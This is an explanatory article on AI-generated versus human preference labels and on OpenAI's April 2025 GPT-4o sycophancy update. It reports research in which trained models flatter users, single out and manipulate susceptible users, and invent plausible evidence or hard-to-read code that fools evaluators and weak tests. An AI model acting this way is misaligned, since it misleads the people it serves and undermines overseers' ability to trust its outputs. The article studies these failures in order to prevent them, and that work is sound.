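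Open datasets now contain both AI and human labels. GPT-4 judged the responses in UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used collections from 2023. HelpSteer3, released in 2025, contains human comparisons, and its science and coding portion came from annotators with relevant degrees or software engineering experience. Anthropic and Meta still collect human preference data, but neither company has published what share of its comparisons people make.

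The labeler doesn't have to be a large model. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a model with only 125 million parameters on 30% of the human comparisons in Anthropic's dataset and had it label the rest. They weighted each new label by the small model's confidence:

C = 2 (P − 0.5)

The weight of each choice depends on P, the probability that the small model gives to that choice. A choice with P = 0.75 gets a weight of 0.5, and one with P = 0.5 gets zero. A larger policy trained on the small model's labels did better than one trained on all the human labels, even when the small model was trained on only 20% of the human labels.

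This result is possible because human labels are noisy, and a model that has learned the general pattern can be more consistent than the people who labeled the data. But a reward model judged the final policies, and it may have scored that consistency higher than people would. The small labeler is also a reward model fitted to one batch, and the experiment did not test it on outputs from a policy that had moved away from that batch. Even 20% of the dataset was about 34,000 human comparisons.

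In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used at most 500 human labels to train a simple classifier on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a response. The classifier then labeled about 50,000 pairs of responses. On Anthropic's data, its labels matched the human labels 57% to 62% of the time, while five language models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters did no better than chance when asked directly which response was better.

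The largest of the five, Qwen 3 14B, matched GPT-4's labels 90% of the time in Nectar and 71% of the time in UltraFeedback, but it matched the human labels in Anthropic's data 47% of the time. Part of the difference probably comes from how noisy and difficult each dataset is, but high agreement with another AI labeler does not guarantee agreement with people.

### Asking people about the hard cases

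AI labels are often right on easy comparisons, so a developer can save human effort for harder ones. In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) built a system that looks for the comparisons an AI labeler probably got wrong.

GPT-4o first labels every pair, following principles the end user wrote. The system fits a reward model to those labels, then sorts the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice than the rejected response. Pairs whose labels fit the general pattern are at the top of the list. Pairs at the bottom are those where the reward model scores the rejected response higher, even though it was trained on the opposite label.

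The margins form a curve with two bends, which the system uses as boundaries. It keeps GPT-4o's labels for pairs above the upper bend. At the bottom of the curve, where the reward model's scores strongly contradict GPT-4o's labels, it reverses the labels without human review. People label pairs starting just above that region, where GPT-4o's label is doubtful but the reward model's scores aren't strong enough evidence to reverse it.

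The system then fits a new reward model to the human labels and the more trustworthy AI labels. Each human label appears several times in the training data so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh it. The new model produces a new ranking, and the process repeats. Xu and colleagues got the best results by running this process on a quarter of the dataset, with people labeling roughly a quarter of the pairs in that subset, and then having the final reward model label the whole dataset.

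The process used 6% of the human labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and 7% of those in the Reddit data. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% for Reddit summaries. Five rounds of the same process without any human labels left accuracy at about 75% on both datasets, so the new information came from people.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on four versions of each dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, compared their outputs with those of the imitation model. The table shows how often Claude preferred the DPO policy's output.

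| Labels used | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels worked better than the full set of human labels, probably because the final reward model had smoothed out inconsistencies, as in Afzali and colleagues' work. But the accuracy figures are surprisingly high given how often people disagreed in the projects that produced these datasets. Xu and colleagues probably tested the reward model on more predictable labels, so a developer with ordinary labelers may need more than 7%.

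The selection rule can also miss consistent labeling errors. If GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns that preference, and the mislabeled pairs end up at the top of the list, where the system accepts the labels. As a safeguard, the user checks a sample from the top, less than 0.1% of the data. This check can expose a major misunderstanding but could easily miss a milder bias. All the pairs came from fixed datasets, so the experiments measured how much human work a batch requires, not how often a developer needs a new batch. A developer could apply the same rule to each new batch of the policy's outputs.

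### Automatic checks and written criteria

Some tasks don't need comparisons. A program can check a math answer against a known solution, or run code on a set of tests. It applies the same check however far the policy has moved from its starting point, so distribution shift doesn't make the score unreliable. The policy can still exploit a weak test, for example by writing code that handles only the tested cases. Someone then has to write a better test, but doesn't have to compare thousands of new outputs.

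When no program can check an answer, a language model can grade it against written criteria. OpenAI's staff wrote the rules for its models' refusals, while in *RLTHF* the end user supplies the principles. The criteria for ResearchQA, a collection of scientific questions, draw on published survey articles, so the researchers who wrote those articles unknowingly supplied much of the judgment. Human work therefore shifts from comparing outputs to deciding what makes an output good.

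Criteria cover only what their writers thought of and could put into words. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that people who collect comparisons often leave the criteria vague on purpose, especially when the labelers are experts, and expect the reward model to infer what matters. Tone, humor and good judgment about what to leave out are easier to recognize than to define, so a comparison can record a preference the labeler couldn't have explained.

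A model may also fail to apply written criteria. Galatolo and Beloucif gave their small judge models a set of criteria and, for some judges, used an automatic method to improve the instructions over 300 attempts. The judges' accuracy hardly changed.

### How good is 68% agreement?

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, measured how often a commercial model agrees with ordinary users. They started with 155,577 votes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers to their own prompts. They left out ties and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge the remaining pairs. Gemini chose the same response as the user 68% of the time.

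InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers and labelers agreed 63% of the time. A judge can exceed the 63% that Galatolo and Beloucif treated as a ceiling for any labeler of Anthropic's data. If it always picks the response most people prefer, it will match a random person more often than two random people match each other.

A judge that matches individual votes 68% of the time can be a better or worse labeler than a typical person, depending on how often people agree with one another. Suppose all pairs are equally hard and people's mistakes are independent. If two people agree 73% of the time, each sides with the majority about 84% of the time and the judge does so about 77% of the time, so the judge is worse. If two people agree only 63% of the time, each sides with the majority about 76% of the time and the judge does so about 85% of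 the time, so the judge is better. Driss and colleagues didn't report how often Arena users agree with one another, so the 68% alone isn't enough to tell whether Gemini was an adequate substitute.

Their training experiment is more informative. They fitted small reward models to 45,000 human labels, 110,000 Gemini labels, or both, and tested them on held-out comparisons. The human labels gave better results than the Gemini labels, though there were fewer than half as many. Adding the Gemini labels to the human ones didn't help. Random mistakes would tend to average out over 110,000 labels, so Gemini's choices probably differed systematically from people's. Systematic differences are also more dangerous than random mistakes, because a policy can learn to exploit them.

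### Citations as a test case

Hou and colleagues looked for such differences in answers to scientific questions. They used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where researchers judged pairs of answers that cited papers, and 169 from ResearchQA. Four open models judged the same pairs: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge responses. Hou and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of an answer related to its chance of winning, with the other features held constant.

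On SciArena, people preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources but contained fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.5-point lower chance. Variety had a larger effect on the AI judges' choices, at 5.2 to 7.5 points. The number of citations had no significant effect with Gemma and Qwen but lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic. Gemma and Qwen also strongly favored longer answers, while people showed no reliable preference about length.

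A more worrying difference appeared in ResearchQA, where some answers cited sources missing from their reference lists or listed sources they never cited. Each standard deviation increase in these mismatches lowered an answer's chances of being preferred by human judges by 10.1 points. None of the AI judges penalized mismatches nearly as heavily, although they were instructed to consider "appropriate use of citations". Training a policy on their labels would therefore do little to discourage these errors.

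The AI judges penalized some errors in references. When Hou and colleagues replaced publication dates with wrong years or scrambled the words in titles, all four judges became less likely to choose the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. But wrong years in the past reduced that likelihood more than years in the future, even though a future date is obviously wrong. Attaching the wrong web addresses to the references had little effect. Unlike the human judges, the AI judges had no access to the cited papers, so some of the gap might close if AI labelers could look things up.

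These are correlations from two datasets, and only the larger has enough comparisons for precise estimates. Still, they show that a single agreement rate is a poor basis for choosing an AI labeler, because two models can agree with people equally often and still reward different habits.

### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A developer who can measure how AI labels differ from human ones may be able to subtract the difference. Xia, Xia and colleagues did this in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), using a large set of AI labels and a smaller set of pairs that both people and the AI labeled.

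A small sample of human labels can correct an AI judge's bias, while the judge's labels on a much larger set keep the estimate of people's preferences precise. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. In a sample of 500 pairs that people also label, the judge picks the longer answer 69% of the time and people pick it 59% of the time. The judge's bias is about 10 points, so a better estimate of people's preference across all the pairs is 60%.

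Xia and colleagues applied the same correction to the training loss. In their version of DPO, called debiased DPO, the loss is

corrected loss = L(AI labels, large set) − [L(AI labels, small set) − L(human labels, small set)]

The part in brackets estimates how much the AI's mistakes distort the loss. If a different model wrote the responses in the small set, each pair also gets a weight so that the small set represents the large one. These weights are calculated in much the same way as Ackermann and colleagues' weights.

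They proved a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. Apart from constants and errors in the weights, the limit depends on

√(v/N) + √(v d/n)

Here N is the number of AI labels, n is the number of human labels, v measures how complex the policy is, and d is the rate at which the AI disagrees with people. With human labels alone, the second term would be √(v/n). At a disagreement rate of 32%, as in the Arena data, each human label is therefore worth about three used alone, provided that AI labels are plentiful. At 10% disagreement, each would be worth ten. Some human labels are still needed unless the AI never disagrees with people.

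In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI labeler, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, ordinary DPO on the mixed labels won 65.0% of comparisons with reference summaries. Debiased DPO won 78.8%, close to the 80.4% for a policy trained on only true labels. But random reversals are easier to correct than a consistent preference for long answers. In a more realistic test on dialogue, a small Qwen model served as the AI labeler and a larger one stood in for the human. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, while training on only the larger model's labels gave 83.7%. None of these tests included a policy trained on the small human set alone, so they don't show how much the AI labels added.

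A second method, debiased identity preference optimization, comes closer to replacing later rounds of human labeling. The policy writes new responses throughout training, an AI judges them, and the method uses the existing sample of human labels to correct the AI's judgments, without relying on the Bradley-Terry formula. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, well below the 85.3% reached with only true labels. The correction assumes that the responses people labeled are still reasonably likely under the current policy. As the policy moves away from them, the correction's weights become extreme, as they did for Ackermann and colleagues, and the developer needs a new human sample, though it can be small.

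Driss and colleagues used a small trusted set to decide how much weight to give each training comparison. They trained a reward model on a mixture of human and Gemini labels, calculated how a slight change in each comparison's weight would affect the model's accuracy on the trusted set, adjusted the weights and repeated the process. With these weights, the mixture gave better results than the human labels alone. The method can also reduce the influence of bad votes, such as those Arena had flagged as coming from bots. Weights learned with a reward model of half a billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion, so a developer doesn't have to relearn the weights for every model.

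### What people still label

Most of these methods need human comparisons to train the first reward model or labeler. The number ranges from the 500 that Galatolo and Beloucif used to a full conventional dataset for MetaRM. *RLTHF* instead starts with AI labels and brings people in afterward.

Human labels are also the standard for calibrating AI labels. Calibration takes fewer human comparisons than training on human labels alone, but the comparisons have to be good. For general chat, Driss and colleagues used a trusted set of 3,000 votes on sophisticated, specialized prompts, which make up only about 5.5% of Arena's data.

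New subjects and new groups of users also need human labels. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In a language model without preference training, the activations for preferred and rejected responses differed clearly, but the difference shrank or disappeared in the version its developers had trained on preferences. Training a model on one group's preferences may therefore make it a worse judge of another's. If so, developers can't simply use the latest chatbot to label responses for every group.

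The last use is final evaluation, which researchers often do with a model. Dou and colleagues had people compare the finished policies. The others relied on reward models or on language models such as Claude and GPT-4o mini. In some of Xia and colleagues' tests, the same small Qwen model supplied the labels that stood in for human ones and judged the results. If a labeler and a final judge both favor long answers, a policy's padding will go undetected until people read its answers.

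## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when new human feedback made the model worse

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers gave OpenAI a large supply of fresh human judgments. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with these ratings as part of the reward, but withdrew it within days because the model flattered people.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of the update. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear when they need to hear something else. The updated model praised users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

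OpenAI trained GPT-4o with several weighted reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, they probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

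A change of weights can do this even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the rating signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the honest one. If the rating signal has 10% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.6 points. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. (These numbers are only for illustration, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

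It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem, because OpenAI changed several things together and reported no run without the new signal. The ratings also may not have been entirely new to OpenAI's training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, lists them among the signals the company generally uses to teach its models, and attributes the problem to the update's "short-term" focus.

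Meta found similar limits with heart reactions. Han and colleagues' reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to correct the low scores for refusals.

### Why the tests missed it

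The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later described this as "the wrong call".

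The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because one of its measures was the thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. If users reward flattery, a test that counts their ratings will record flattery as an improvement.

Averages can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were open to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were open to it, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

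OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore live for four to five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Neither repair involved collecting new labels and retraining.

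Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavior problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates. It planned to add an early test phase for volunteers and to revise how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

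### Reward-model error and rater error

A reward model can mispredict which answer people would choose, as in the houseplant example. New comparisons correct this reward-model error. But people can also choose an answer that is false or bad for them, which is rater error, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reproduce that error.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of the time raters choose a flattering answer that confirms it over a correct answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits this rate exactly scores the flattering answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The table shows the effect of collecting more comparisons of this kind.

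| Comparisons | Usual range of the estimated lead (95%) | Chance that most raters pick the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.9 to 1.7 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.0 to 0.8 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 to 0.5 | less than one in a billion |

With 10 labels, the reward model has some chance of learning the right lesson by luck. With 1,000, it has practically none.

Training then amplifies the preference. An ideal policy trained with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.41/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1. If the starting policy flattered 20% of the time, the trained one flatters about 94% of the time, even though raters chose flattery only 60% of the time. If the developer shows raters new pairs of the same kind from the trained policy, they again choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, so the new labels show the same preference as the old ones.

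Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this argument in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They assumed unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them exactly, which eliminates reward-model error. The reward still favors agreement with a false belief whenever raters favor it on average, and light training on that reward makes the policy agree more often.

Because the average is of the log odds, strong preferences count for more than mild ones, and raters' firm rejection of the worst flattery can outweigh their mild preference for it elsewhere. For example, if raters choose flattery 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten but reject it 99% of the time on the tenth, the correct answers come out slightly ahead.

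Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. In this test, optimizing a learned reward therefore reduced sycophancy more often than it increased it.

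### How training made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model for human approval affects the people who evaluate it. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote short programs.

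For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

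People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned a bonus for correct judgments. The table shows how much approval rose overall, and how often people approved outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

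| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. On the reading task, the trained policies invented more plausible evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 27% of the full test set.

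Evaluators spent about as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Reinforcement learning itself wasn't the cause either, because when Wen and colleagues trained policies on the known right answers instead, accuracy rose and the policies misled people much less.

This is a serious problem for the idea that fresh labels repair a reward model. If the same evaluators had labeled the trained policies' outputs, they would have marked about two thirds of the wrong reading answers as correct, compared with less than half before training, so the new labels would have been less accurate than the old ones. However, Wen and colleagues did not run a second round of labeling. They also asked whether single outputs were correct, which may be harder than comparing two. Their models were much weaker than current ones, and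 evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

### How strongly people prefer flattery

People often like flattery even when it makes their judgment worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. A random half got a version that endorsed what they had done. These participants rated the chatbot's responses about 9% higher in quality than the others did and trusted it more, but came away surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Their 2026 version in *Science* extends the work to three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

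In actual preference data, people's preference for agreeable responses is weaker and less consistent. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user. In Anthropic's published comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments from people in five countries.

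Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The three datasets also have different conversations, responses and raters, so the way people gave their judgments may not explain the whole difference.

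Human comparisons also can't be the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had learned only to predict text already shifted toward an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor. They mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected to it. All the later versions gave in more often, even those trained only to imitate good responses and not yet trained on preferences.

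Switching to AI labels wouldn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values such as supportiveness and empathy because these tended to reward agreement, and had a language model write grading criteria for them. A small model trained on criteria that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played them down.

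### Better feedback instead of less

Users can give a thumbs-up in a second, and they are rating answers to their own questions, usually before they have seen the consequences of those answers. The problem with the GPT-4o update may therefore have been the kind of feedback OpenAI added, rather than the practice of repeatedly collecting feedback. Developers can change who rates the answers, what instructions the raters follow and when they give their ratings.

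The labelers who rewarded copying in 2019 showed that instructions matter, and who does the rating may matter too. Shapira and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that people who rate answers to their own prompts add to the bias because they tend to share the misconception in the prompt. Thumbs ratings come from users rating answers to their own prompts. It would be easy to test the conjecture by having other people rate the same answers.

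Some evidence supports using more careful raters. The right answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so the reward that misled evaluators least also came from human judgment. Time alone wasn't enough, since the people whose judgments of arguments trained one of the misleading policies had no time limit either. Pooling several people's answers to the question itself probably helped, but this costs much more than asking one person to approve an argument.

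Delaying the judgment has stronger support. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on preferences from a language model that played the customer. One assistant learned from preferences given right after the conversation, and the other from preferences given after the simulated customer found out whether the product met their needs. The researchers then had 200 people use the assistants to make a simulated purchase.

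| Measure | Immediate feedback | Delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The assistants received almost identical immediate ratings, so collecting more of them would not have given a developer a reason to prefer the better one. The result is encouraging but comes from an easy case, where a product either has the required feature or lacks it. Advice about a quarrel is harder to judge, because the person who asked for it may never learn whether it was good.

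OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction resembles this approach, but it will work only if people eventually notice the harm. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. A developer that measures long-term satisfaction by whether people come back may therefore reward flattery again.

Targeted evaluation doesn't depend on users noticing a problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader model matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test responses, so a developer could use a similar model to check each release. Shapira and colleagues proposed also subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. In the 60% example, a penalty of 0.41 points would exactly cancel the raters' bias. They derived the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy but did not train a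 policy with it. They also warned that the program detecting these endorsements would make mistakes on unfamiliar outputs, which a policy could learn to exploit. To keep the detector accurate, a developer would then need new human judgments about whether the model had endorsed something false, rather than about which answer people liked.
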